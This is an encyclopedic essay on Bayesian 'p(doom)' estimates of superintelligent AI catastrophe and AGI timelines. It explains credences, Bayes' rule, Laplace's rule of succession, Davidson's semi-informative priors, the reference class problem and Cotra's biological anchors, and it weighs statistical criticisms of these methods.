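# Bayesian estimates of the arrival and dangers of superintelligent AI, and the statistical case against them

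## Degrees of belief, Bayes' rule and forecasts about superintelligent AI

Bayesian estimates of AI risk are the probabilities people assign to the arrival of superintelligent AI by some date and to a catastrophe caused by it. Superintelligent here means greatly exceeding the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, and a catastrophe means human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Many of the estimates come from rationalist writers and from forecasters they influenced. The rationalists are associated with the websites LessWrong and Slate Star Codex (now Astral Codex Ten), and they treat Bayesian probability as the standard of good reasoning. People informally call their own probability of catastrophe their p(doom).

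Such figures reached a mass audience in September 2026. On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned in a public post accusing the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. The post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend), replied that Coxon was right. He added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," referring to the chance of AI killing all humans. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, reproduced the post and called the rhetoric deranged.

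The dispute that followed was partly about the danger itself and partly about whether to put a number on it. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objected that nobody has observed an AI-caused extinction and that no field has a record of predicting one. Wright (2026), in *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*, argued that the figures are subjective hunches presented as statistics. Rationalists usually answer that a probability only ever expresses the speaker's own uncertainty. How good that answer is depends on which of two meanings "probability" has.

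### Frequency and degree of belief

Most people learn at school to read a probability as a long-run frequency. A die has a one-in-six chance of showing a six because, over many throws, it shows a six about a sixth of the time. Rain forecasts and the odds a surgeon quotes work in much the same way, since they rest on counts of similar days or similar patients. Hubinger's sentence has almost nothing to refer to on this reading, because there is only one human species and one coming decade, and there is no record of comparable cases in which AI killed everyone a tenth of the time.

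The other reading makes a probability a degree of belief, or credence, on a scale from 0 to 1. People plainly have degrees of belief about things they have never counted. The Uncertain Future's *Frequently Asked Questions*, written for a web forecasting tool of 2009, offers a homely example: someone stepping into a road looks left and right for cars and does not look up for falling anvils, though that person has no statistics on anvils. The same text turns such beliefs into numbers by way of bets. A credence of 10% in some event is a willingness to pay up to 10 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens. (Extinction strains the device a little, since nobody could collect.)

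Hubinger's "I personally think" marks his figure as a credence. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning pioneer of neural networks, has put the chance at 10% to 20%. He has also told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess" (quoted in Scribner 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*). These statements are consistent, because people can sincerely hold a guess and act on it. But a listener who learns that a number is a credence has learned something about the speaker, and still has to ask what the speaker's reasons are and whether anyone else should share the belief.

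Most listeners do not hear it that way, and Valentine (2026) thinks they have good reason. The LessWrong post *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"* points out that the probabilities ordinary people meet mostly come from some well-understood procedure, so an expert who gives a number implies that they followed one. A client whose financial adviser put the risk of ruin at 0.05%, and later admitted to having run no calculation, would be angry even if the adviser had believed the figure. This seems right to us as far as it goes, and it weakens the standard defence, because a speaker who says "it was only my credence" also gives up the authority that the number had when people first heard it.

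The wording also changes as others repeat it. In a television discussion that TPT carried, the journalist Amrith Ramkumar repeated Hubinger's "I personally think" as "we think", which made one man's credence sound more like a company's finding.

### Bayes' rule

Bayesians hold that credences should change with evidence in one particular way. Suppose a mechanic thinks there is a 10% chance that a bad pump is what ails a car. The odds on the pump are then 1 to 9. The mechanic hears a rattle, and knows that 60% of cars with a bad pump rattle, against 20% of cars with some other fault. The rattle is three times as probable if the pump is bad, and this factor of 3 is the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule in its odds form is a single multiplication:

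posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

or, for a hypothesis H and evidence E,

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

Here 1/9 × 3 = 3/9, so the odds are now 1 to 3 and the mechanic's credence is 25%. The credence before the evidence is the prior, and the credence after it is the posterior. Counting gives the same result. Of 100 such cars, 10 have a bad pump and 6 of those rattle, while 90 have another fault and 18 of those rattle. So 24 cars rattle, and 6 of them, or 25%, have a bad pump.

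The same arithmetic applies to AI. Someone who starts at 10% for an AI catastrophe, and sees news that seems three times as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in one that isn't, should move to 25%. But the factor of three is now a judgement, like the starting 10%, because we can't observe many worlds and count how often such news appears in each kind.

The prior matters as much as the evidence. A second person who starts at 1% and accepts the same likelihood ratio of 3 ends at about 3%. To reach 25%, that person would need evidence with a combined ratio of 33. Evidence has no effect on a prior of exactly 0% or 100%. Prior odds of zero, for example, stay at zero whatever they are multiplied by. According to an article in Gizmodo, the statistician I. J. Good gave the existence of God a small positive probability so that new data could in principle change his mind.

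### What the coherence arguments fix

The Dutch book argument gives one reason why degrees of belief should obey the rules of probability. Suppose someone has a credence of 60% that AI will cause a catastrophe this century and also 60% that it will not. On the betting reading, this person will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the catastrophe comes, and 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it does not. Exactly one ticket will pay, so the person spends $1.20 to get $1.00 and loses 20 cents either way. A set of bets that guarantees a loss exists whenever someone's credences break the rules of probability, and only then.

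The physicist Richard Cox reached a similar conclusion in 1946 without using betting. He assumed that a single number can express how plausible a statement is, that the plausibility of "A and B" depends only on the plausibility of A and of B given A, and that the plausibility of "not A" depends only on the plausibility of A. Given some technical conditions, any such scale is ordinary probability, perhaps rescaled.

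Cox's theorem and the Dutch book argument are both about how a person's beliefs fit together. A person who gives catastrophe a probability of 10% and its absence 90% is coherent by either standard, and so is a person who gives them 0.001% and 99.999%.

Bayesians disagree about what to require of credences. *The Principal Principle does not imply the Principle of Indifference* (2017) sorts them into three camps. Radical subjective Bayesians require only that credences be coherent and precise. Moderates add the Principal Principle, by which someone who knows the objective chance of an event should adopt it as their credence. Objective Bayesians also add the principle of indifference, by which people should divide their belief equally among the possibilities when no evidence favours any of them.

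The Principal Principle is little help with superintelligence, because nobody knows its objective chance. The principle of indifference does give a probability, but Skillful Reasoning's *The Problem of the Priors* notes that this probability depends on how one lists the possibilities. Catastrophe gets one half if the list is "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", but one third if the list is "catastrophe", "stagnation" and "flourishing", even though nothing about AI has changed.

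### Bayesian statistics and Bayesianism

Much of the later dispute depends on the difference between Bayesian statistics, which is a working method, and Bayesianism, which is a philosophical thesis about all rational belief. A statistician can use the method routinely and still reject the thesis. In Bayesian statistics, the statistician writes down a model of how some data arise, puts a prior on its unknown quantities, computes the posterior, and in good practice checks whether the fitted model could have produced the data. Bayesianism holds that a person should have a credence in every proposition they can consider, including one about a unique future event, and should update those credences by Bayes' rule.

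*The Secret Life of I. J. Good* (Zabell, 2023) recounts how Good learned Bayesian methods from Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, where the two worked on the German navy's Enigma cipher machine from 1941. The machine used three wheels from a set of eight, placed in order, which gives 8 × 7 × 6 = 336 arrangements. Turing computed the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an intercepted message was under one setting than under its rivals. He then took ten times the ratio's base-10 logarithm, in units he called decibans, so that clerks could add up evidence instead of multiplying. A ratio of 3 is worth about 4.8 decibans. If all 336 arrangements are equally probable at first, the odds on any one are 1 to 335, and it takes about 25 decibans of evidence to make them even.

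The codebreakers also had a rule for hypotheses that cover several cases. Suppose that, if a setting is right, the message has a two-thirds chance of being a weather report, and that the evidence favours the setting by a factor of 4 if it is one and by a factor of 1 if it isn't. The factor for the setting as a whole is the weighted average, 2/3 × 4 + 1/3 × 1 = 3. "Superintelligence will end in catastrophe" also covers many different cases, but people have to choose the weights by judgement, whereas Hut 8, where Turing and Good worked, could get them from past messages.

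The codebreakers also found out quickly whether they were right, because a correct setting turned the intercepted text into readable German. Their success is good evidence for Bayesian statistics under those conditions, but much weaker evidence that the same formula, using numbers from intuition, gives reliable answers about events that have never happened.

### From Good's machine to The Uncertain Future

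Good gave the idea of superintelligence its classic form in his 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, according to quotations from the paper collected on organism.earth.

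That forecast amounts to a credence above 50% that such a machine would be built by the end of 2000, and none was. One miss does not show that a forecaster is poorly calibrated, since a person who says 60% should be wrong four times in ten. Today's p(doom) estimates concern the danger of such a machine, whereas Good wrote that the survival of man depended on building one early.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist whose essays did much to form the rationalist movement, turned the link between Bayes and AI into a programme. Yudkowsky wrote a beginner's introduction to Bayes' theorem and then a longer sequel, *Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation*, which compares probability to a limited lump of clay, since putting more on one outcome means taking it from another. To make people allocate probability carefully, Yudkowsky looks for a way to score forecasts that meets two demands. Forecasters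 should get their best expected score by giving their honest probabilities, and the total should be the same whether they score two events separately or together. Because the probability of two events together is a product (0.60 × 0.25 = 0.15, say), while scores add, the score has to be the logarithm of the probability given to what happened.

Yudkowsky holds that someone who assigns a 2% probability to each of fifty independent events should see about one of them happen. This agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies is called calibration, and it means that degrees of belief are still tested against frequencies. The test reveals little about a single forecast of extinction. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% probability of extinction within the decade and another gives 1%. If humanity survives, their logarithmic scores (base 2) are −0.15 and −0.01 bits, a gap too small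 to tell them apart. If humanity does not survive, the gap is large, but nobody would be left to record it. Yudkowsky conceded that the essay did not represent a consensus among Bayesian researchers.

In 2009 the Singularity Institute, a research organisation Yudkowsky co-founded (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), applied this outlook in The Uncertain Future, a web application for estimating when human-level AI would arrive. Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues (2009) presented it in *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism*. They complained that well-known futurists each told one vivid story without probabilities, and that even experts put too much confidence in stories they can easily picture. To address this, they split the question into parts. The front page, MIRI's *Visualizing "The Future According to You"*, lists four: whether human-level AI is possible in principle,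 how long it would take if business went on as usual, how a nuclear or other catastrophe would affect the research, and how much brain-boosting methods would speed it up.

The user drew a probability distribution for each quantity, such as how long computer chips would keep improving at their historical pace, and could defer to experts' opinions shown alongside. The program combined these distributions in a Bayes net, a diagram of variables in which each one's probabilities depend on the variables that feed into it, and returned a distribution over dates. Many users found that they had given the story they thought most likely less than half of their total probability. Two people who disagreed about the date could also look for the input on which they differed, which was probably the tool's most useful feature.

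The program calculated its output from the user's own beliefs, which its designers acknowledged might be unreliable. In The Uncertain Future's answers to users, they warn that people who make up probabilities tend to be overconfident, and that their guesses shift towards any number they have recently seen. They also admit that the model treated the inputs as independent when they were not. For instance, if copying a brain required detail down to single neurons, it would need both more computing power and better scanning technology, but the program let these two requirements vary separately.

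In the same document, a user worries about assigning 5% to something whose "real" probability turns out to have been one in a million. The reply is that this is probably fine, because someone who says 5% expects, about 19 times in 20, to learn later that the right figure is close to zero, whereas moving from one in a million up to 5% would be a much worse surprise. That reasoning holds for a single estimate, but by Yudkowsky's own standard it fails as a habit, because someone who gives 5% to each of a hundred remote possibilities expects about five of them to come true.

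### What a p(doom) figure refers to

Even a sincere and coherent credence must be about a specific claim. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) recalls the psychologist Philip Tetlock's two requirements for forecasts: an event that observers can check and a deadline. Many p(doom) figures meet neither. Scribner observes that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society.

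| Source of the figure | Figure | Event | Deadline | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, September 2026 | over 10% | AI kills all humans | ten years | Newport |
| Hubinger, earlier | about 80% | "existential risk from AI" | none reported | Wright |
| Hinton | 10–20% | AI causes human extinction | none reported | Axios |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none reported | Axios |
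| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | "p(doom)" | none reported | Scribner |
| AIRO, a project using AI forecasters | under 0.5%; under 5% | AI kills roughly a billion people | 2030; 2050 | Harford |

Hubinger's two figures do not necessarily contradict each other or reflect a change of mind. Existential risk usually covers permanent loss of control as well as extinction, and the earlier figure had no ten-year limit. If, for illustration, half of an 80% risk fell within the decade and half of those cases killed everyone, the chance of extinction within the decade would be 20%, which is over 10%. Forecasts of vaguer events cannot be compared this way. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote in the same week of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", and Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, reasonably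 asked which outcomes those would be.

Forecasts can be misquoted on dates as easily as on events. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly, then a few lines later gives it as "by 2030". A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years is about 1% a year, while the same risk spread between September 2026 and the end of 2030 is nearly 2.5% a year. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) mentions a 30% chance of extinction within five years, or about 7% a year, as a view that is not extreme in some circles.

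Some forecasts are also conditional. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that same week, wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, as Axios reported. This is a strong claim about what would follow, but it doesn't include the probability that people will build superintelligence that way. Hubinger's figure has an implicit condition. He called the risk from existing models "low", according to ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026), and said he was worried about AI that might soon develop and improve itself.

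If we ignore catastrophes from weaker systems, the chance of catastrophe within a decade is the chance that superintelligence arrives in that decade, multiplied by the chance that, if it does, it causes a catastrophe before the decade ends. One person may put these at 20% and 50%, and another at 80% and 12.5%. Both have a p(doom) of 10%, though they disagree about when superintelligence will arrive and how dangerous it is.

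## Estimating when AI arrives from how long it has not arrived

The simplest estimate of when superintelligence will arrive starts from the fact that it has not arrived yet. Most accounts date AI research to a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, and one of the field's central aims from early on was to build a machine with general human intelligence. If each year since then counts as one attempt, 2026 is the 70th failure. Using the observed frequency of 0 successes in 70 attempts as the estimate would put the chance of success in 2027 at zero, which is far too confident. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a way around this problem more than two centuries ago.

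### Laplace's rule of succession

Laplace asked how probable it is that the sun will rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen every day so far. After three sunrises the observed frequency is 100%, but three days are too few to justify certainty. Laplace assumed that each day has the same unknown chance p of a sunrise, and that before any observations every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally probable.

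For AI, let p be the chance that a year of research succeeds. For any given p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. The average of this over all values of p from 0 to 1 is

P(n failures) = ∫ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 1)

The chance that the next attempt fails too is the chance of n + 1 failures divided by the chance of n failures, which is (n + 1)/(n + 2). What is left over is the chance of success:

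P(next attempt succeeds | n failures) = 1/(n + 2)

This is Laplace's rule of succession. After 70 failures, it gives a 1/72 chance of success in 2027, or 1.4%. The chance of ten more failures, from 2027 to 2036, is 1/81 divided by 1/71, or 71/81, so the chance of success in that period is 10/81, about 12%.

Laplace's rule looks much worse when applied to the start of AI research. In 1956, with no failures yet, it gave a 1/2 chance that AI would arrive in the first year and a 10/11 chance, or 91%, that it would arrive in the first ten. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, objects that ambitious research projects rarely succeed so quickly, and that a forecaster who starts out much too optimistic will still be too optimistic after taking the failures into account. He compares the rule to guessing that a month-old building will stand for about another month. Most people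 know that buildings last for years, but the rule doesn't take that knowledge into account.

### Adding what people know about hard projects

Davidson wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving. He keeps Laplace's constant but unknown chance of success, and lets the forecaster choose how probable success was on the first attempt. Call that probability 1/k. The forecaster no longer treats all values of p alike, but gives each one a weight of (k − 1)(1 − p)^(k − 2), which favours small values when k is large. The same steps as before then lead to

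P(n failures) = (k − 1)/(k + n − 1)

P(next attempt succeeds | n failures) = 1/(k + n)

P(success within m more attempts | n failures) = m/(k + n + m − 1)

Setting k = 2 gives Laplace's rule, with its 12% chance of success in the next ten years. Davidson prefers k = 300, which lowers that chance to 10/(300 + 70 + 10 − 1) = 10/379, or about 2.6%. The year by which success has an even chance moves from 2097 with k = 2 to 2395 with k = 300.

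Since k and n enter the formula only as a sum, choosing k = 300 is equivalent to using Laplace's prior and adding 298 unobserved years of failure to the 70 observed ones.

Davidson calls the result a "semi-informative" prior. He asks the reader to imagine someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since been told once a year how many AI researchers there were, how much computation they used and that they had not succeeded. This person can use general knowledge about how long hard projects take, but knows nothing about what AI systems can do. Success means artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Davidson defines as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than the human would cost. Superintelligence is harder to achieve, so if cost is ignored, it should be no more likely than AGI by any given date.

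### How far the inputs decide the answer

The table applies the formula to the years 2027 to 2036, for several values of k and three dates, all discussed by Davidson, from which a forecaster might start counting failures. He estimates that computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable around 2000, at about a billion dollars. Philosophers began trying to represent rational thought as a system of symbols around 1650.

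| k | Counting from 2000 (26 failures) | Counting from 1956 (70 failures) | Counting from 1650 (376 failures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27% | 12% | 2.6% |
| 50 | 12% | 7.8% | 2.3% |
| 100 | 7.4% | 5.6% | 2.1% |
| 300 | 3.0% | 2.6% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 0.9% | 0.7% |

With the start fixed at 1956, raising k from 2 to 1,000 cuts the estimated probability by a factor of 13. The start date matters a great deal if k is small, meaning the forecaster initially thought the problem easy, and very little if k is large. A forecaster who uses Laplace's k = 2 but counts from 1650 gets 2.6%, the same as one who uses k = 300 and counts from 1956.

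The record of failures provides very little evidence about the value of k. If k is 300, the chance of seeing 70 failures was 299/369, or 81%. If k is 1,000, it was 999/1,069, or 93%. The likelihood ratio in favour of 1,000 is therefore only 1.15, or about 0.6 of Turing's decibans. Yet the two values give forecasts that differ almost threefold.

The failures are evidence against very optimistic priors. If k is 10, the chance of 70 failures was only 11%. Someone who began with equal credence in k = 10, k = 100 and k = 1,000 should now give them probabilities of 7%, 36% and 57%, and put the chance of success by 2036 at 3.3%. Davidson drew a similar conclusion from the record to 2020. In his model, the long run of failures is a good reason to doubt very confident forecasts of early arrival, but it could not by itself push the probability for 2036 much below 5%. Anyone with a lower figure must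 have thought before the research began that AGI would probably take centuries, or be relying on evidence from outside the model.

The unit of a trial matters too, though not in every way. Counting in months makes no difference if the forecaster adjusts k to match. With k = 300 in years, there was an even chance of success within 299 years, or 3,588 months, so k in months is 3,589 and the chance for the next 120 months is 120/4,548, again 2.6%. (Someone who forgot to adjust k would get 9.5%.)

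Changing the unit does affect the answer when it changes how many trials fit into a year. A field with twice as many researchers presumably gets more done, so Davidson defines a trial as a fixed percentage increase in the total work that AI researchers have done. In the shorter account that Open Philanthropy published, research fields typically grow by about 4% a year and AI research by about 11%, judging by the number of papers. If each 4% increase is one trial, AI gets 11/4 = 2.75 trials a year, which makes about 193 failures since 1956 and 27.5 trials in the next ten years. With k still at 300, the chance of success by 2036 is about 5%, twice the figure when each calendar year is one trial.

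Davidson also tried defining a trial by the computation that goes into the largest AI system. OpenAI's measurements on an image-recognition task suggested to him that 1% more research effort was worth about 5% more computation, so he counted each 20% increase in computation as one trial. Computation was growing much faster than that, which raised the estimate again. This definition also made the estimate depend on forecasts of computing growth.

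### Davidson's estimate of 2021

Davidson estimated the chance of AGI by the end of 2036, given that every trial up to the end of 2020 had failed. His central estimates were 4% when he measured trials in calendar years, 8% in researchers' work and 15% in computation. To combine them, he gave each kind of trial an initial weight of 30%, gave the remaining 10% to the possibility that AGI cannot be built, and adjusted the weights by how well each option had predicted the failures. The combined estimate was 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100.

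His low estimate, a 1% probability of AI by 2036, used k = 1,000, ignored computation and assigned a 20% probability to AI being impossible. His high estimate, 18%, used k = 100 and put most of the weight on late start dates and on researchers and computation. He said he chose the weights by intuition, and he warned that different people using the framework would get different results.

Davidson also calculated how his estimate would change if AGI had not arrived by 2025. His central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 would fall from 8.0% to 4.6%, mainly because fewer years would be left. AGI did not arrive by 2025, so a person following the model would have nearly halved their estimate over five years in which AI systems improved enormously. The model does not account for that improvement, because it records only that each year ended without AGI.

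### The reference class problem

The choice of k is supposed to rest on how often similar projects have succeeded, but someone has to decide which projects are similar. The development of AGI belongs to many classes of event, each with its own base rate, and the rules of probability don't determine which to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In *Mayo Casualties of O-Bayesianism and Williamson response*, Mayo (2021) argues that a probability for one particular trial requires a model, and she does not see how the objective Bayesian Jon Williamson can supply one without facing this problem. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have since made the lack of a suitable class central to their case against using such numbers in policy.

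Davidson relies most on the class of ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. Some of these efforts have succeeded within decades. Physicists did not know of the strong nuclear force in 1930 and had built an atomic bomb by 1945. Nobody had made a sustained and controlled flight in a heavier-than-air machine before 1900, and by 1969 people had walked on the moon. Davidson lists 11 such achievements, with a median completion time of 75 years, and admits that the list favours successes. Allowing for that, he suggests a 25% chance of success in the first 100 years, which corresponds to k = 300. His optimistic estimate is 50% in 50 years, or k of about 50. He thinks it unreasonable to go below about 5% in 50 years, or k of about 1,000.

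Transformative technologies are much rarer. Davidson counts two developments that changed work and society as deeply as AGI might, the Neolithic Revolution and the Industrial Revolution. Two in 10,000 years gives an annual chance of 1 in 5,000. But technology now advances much faster than it did in the Stone Age, and if the chance of a transformation is proportional to technological progress, the same two events imply an annual chance around 1957 of between 1 in 130 and 1 in 40. These rates cover every possible transformative technology, so the rate for AGI alone should be lower. The class contains only two cases, and counting progress instead of years raises the rate by a factor of at least 38.

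Other writers describe superintelligence as a new species. Davidson does not use this reference class, which helps little because the estimate depends on how one describes the species. The probability is close to one for any new species, since evolution produces them all the time, but close to zero for a species able to build advanced technology, which has appeared once in more than half a billion years of animal life.

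| Reference class | k | Chance of success, 2027 to 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious goals of scientific fields | 50 to 1,000 | 0.9% to 7.8% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 170 | 4.0% |
| Transformative technologies, by progress (Davidson's more cautious rate) | at least 130 | at most 4.8% |
| Transformative technologies, by calendar year | at least 5,000 | at most 0.2% |
| New species able to build technology | about 500 million | about 1 in 50 million |

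The conjectures come from a study by the research group AI Impacts of how long mathematicians took to settle well-known problems. Davidson considers this his best data but his least relevant class, since proving a theorem may be nothing like building AGI. The data for his most relevant class is weaker. Reviewers suggested other classes, including hard business problems and ancient ambitions such as immortality, turning lead into gold and flying to the moon.

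Davidson responds by using several classes, weighting them by relevance and treating each result as only suggestive. This is sensible, and it guards against picking one class because it gives a welcome answer, but the forecaster must still use judgement to choose the classes and the weights. Davidson calls his own arguments for k "fairly weak" and thinks a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three or more in either direction.

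### Exchangeability

Even if everyone agreed on the class and on k, the formula would still assume that the trials are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their results leaves the joint probability unchanged. Under Laplace's rule, for example, a success followed by a failure has probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, and so does a failure followed by a success. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that anyone who regards an endless series of yes-or-no trials as exchangeable must forecast as if each trial had the same unknown chance p of success, with some prior over p. Laplace and Davidson differ only in the prior they use.

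Exchangeability is often a reasonable assumption. Recht (2026) uses the life table of the astronomer Edmond Halley as an example in *Every Day You See One More Card*, a lecture on turning past frequencies into odds. In Halley's data, 1.668% of the population were aged 25 and 1.647% were aged 26, so he put the odds that a 25-year-old would live another year at about 80 to 1. Recht explains that a forecaster who accepts that forecasters should be judged by their track records, and that future cases are effectively the same as past ones, must give every future case the same probability, set by the observed frequency. Halley did not also need to believe that chance governs who dies.

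Suppose an event happened in a fraction f of past cases, and a forecaster gave it probability q every time. The forecaster's average squared error is f(1 − q)² + (1 − f)q², which is smallest when q = f. Halley's f came from a whole population. For AI, f is 0 in 70 years, so a forecast of 0% every year would have scored best, and it would keep a perfect record until the year AGI arrived. Laplace's rule gives 1.4% for 2027 instead of zero only because of its prior.

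Halley's method worked because the 25-year-olds of one year are much like those of the next, but years of AI research are much less alike. Davidson estimates that a dollar bought about a hundred billion times as much computation in 2020 as in 1956. Under exchangeability, however, someone in 1956 had to give 1957 and 2027 the same chance of success. After accounting for the failures in between, the chance for 2027 is 1/370, lower than the 1/300 for 1957, which is implausible given how much computers improved.

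Davidson accepts that AGI was more likely in 1970 than in 1957. One way to account for this is to count increases in computation instead of years, which puts more trials in the later years. But the forecaster must still assume that each trial is equally likely to succeed, so that a 20% increase in computation was as promising in 1956 as it is today. The record can't confirm this, because no increase has yet produced AGI.

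Critics object to more than the dates. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), a visual guide to the report, describes the model as a sequence of Bernoulli trials, which are independent attempts with the same chance of success. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, replied that it makes no sense to talk about a clear-cut "first trial" in the development of AGI, and called the prior "useless".

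Davidson replies that forecasters can use the formula without believing that the trials are real. It assigns a probability to each possible waiting time, and a forecaster can choose k by asking how likely success seemed within 50 or 100 years. He also tested models in which researchers must solve several separate problems before they have AGI. When he held the chance of success in the first 100 years fixed, these models gave very low probabilities early on, but after a few decades their probabilities were within a factor of two of the simple model's.

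This is a good answer to the complaint about trials, but the agreement depends on the forecaster not knowing how many problems are left. Davidson calculates that, with Laplace's k = 2 and the record to 2020, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 20% if one problem remains, 4% if two independent problems remain, and 0.8% if three do. Which problems researchers have and haven't solved can therefore matter more than the whole history of failure, but the method leaves this information out.

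### The reply that better evidence will override the prior

Defenders of such priors can accept most of this. Davidson meant 8% as a starting point for people to revise after looking at what AI systems can do and how fast they are improving. In 2021 he thought this evidence would lower the probability for the next few years, because the best systems were far from AGI. Systems have since advanced so much that an estimate that ignores them is probably too low.

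How well the reply works depends on the strength of the further evidence. Three forecasters who count 70 failures from 1956, using k = 2, k = 300 and k = 1,000, would give success by 2036 probabilities of 12%, 2.6% and 0.9%. To reach even odds, they would need evidence with likelihood ratios of about 7, 37 and 107. If they all accept evidence with a ratio of 1,000, they end at 99%, 96% and 90%, and their starting points hardly matter. If the ratio is 10, they end at 58%, 21% and 9%, and still disagree about whether AGI by 2036 is likely.

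*Dennis Lindley's "Philosophy of Statistics"* (2012), a post on Mayo's blog, revives a question that the statistician R. A. Fisher asked in the 1930s: why would anyone want a prior that lets people's background beliefs influence the result, or need one designed to influence it as little as possible? A Bayesian can answer that Bayes' rule has to start somewhere, and that an explicit k, like the inputs to The Uncertain Future, lets people see where they disagree. But this defence has a weakness, because the prior is harmless when the other evidence is overwhelming, and in that case it is also nearly redundant. Davidson himself gives the example of the next iPhone, whose release date nobody needs a prior for once Apple has announced it.

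Overriding the prior also requires evidence that it does not already include. Davidson's central estimate gives an initial 30% weight to trials that consist of growth in computation. Someone who starts from his 8% and then raises it because computation is growing fast counts part of that growth twice.

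## Estimating when AI arrives from trends in computing and ability

A Laplace-style prior leaves out how capable AI systems have become and how fast developers are adding computing power. To use this information, forecasters usually choose a quantity that has grown steadily, decide what level of it would be enough, and extend the trend to that level. Three such models have shaped the debate since 2020. Their builders have found it much easier to measure the trend than to say what level is enough.

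### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a senior researcher at Open Philanthropy, wrote a draft report forecasting the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. *Grokking Bioanchors*, Epoch AI's visual guide to the draft, explains that Cotra treated computation as a key bottleneck. This let her ask when somebody could afford enough computation instead of when researchers would succeed. She counted computation in FLOP (floating-point operations), which are single steps of arithmetic.

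Nobody knew how much computing was enough, so Cotra looked to biology. A common estimate is that the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP a second. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so growing up and getting an education takes about 10^24 FLOP. Evolving a brain that could learn so much took far more, about 10^41 FLOP if one adds up the activity of all the nervous systems along the way. Cotra adjusted these totals, added four other estimates, and weighted each as a rival hypothesis.

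| Anchor | What sets the computation needed | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's activity from birth to adulthood | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Training a brain-sized network on tasks with feedback after seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with feedback after hours or days | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback after weeks to years | 15% |
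| Genome | Training a network with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | The activity of nervous systems throughout evolution | 10% |
| None of these | More than the anchors imply | 10% |

The neural-network anchors carry 65% of the weight. They use empirical rules for how many training examples a network of a given size needs, and each example takes more computation if the network has to act for longer before it gets feedback on its performance.

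For each future year, Cotra multiplied what a developer would spend on one training run by the FLOP a dollar would buy. She assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years and that better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three years. Spending would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to about 1% of a large country's output. The probability for a year t is then a weighted sum over the anchors:

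P(enough by t) = Σ weight × P(computation needed ≤ computation affordable in t)

If algorithmic efficiency also doubles every two and a half years, the three trends multiply effective computation by 2^(1/2.5 + 1/2.5 + 1/2) = 2^1.3, or about 2.5, each year. At that rate, a developer who is short by a factor of 1,000 closes the gap in just under eight years. The unadjusted lifetime and evolution figures differ by a factor of 10^17, which takes 43 years to cover at the same rate, or 17 years if effective computation grows tenfold a year. The estimated date therefore depends about as much on the assumed growth rate as on the choice of biological figure.

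*Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander's 2022 review on his blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the report's probabilities as 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra gave 2050 as her own overall median. Her *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, from August 2022, moved the median to about 2040, with 15% by 2030 and 35% by 2036. She changed her estimate partly because she had come to think that a system able to automate AI research would be enough, and that developers might train one on short tasks.

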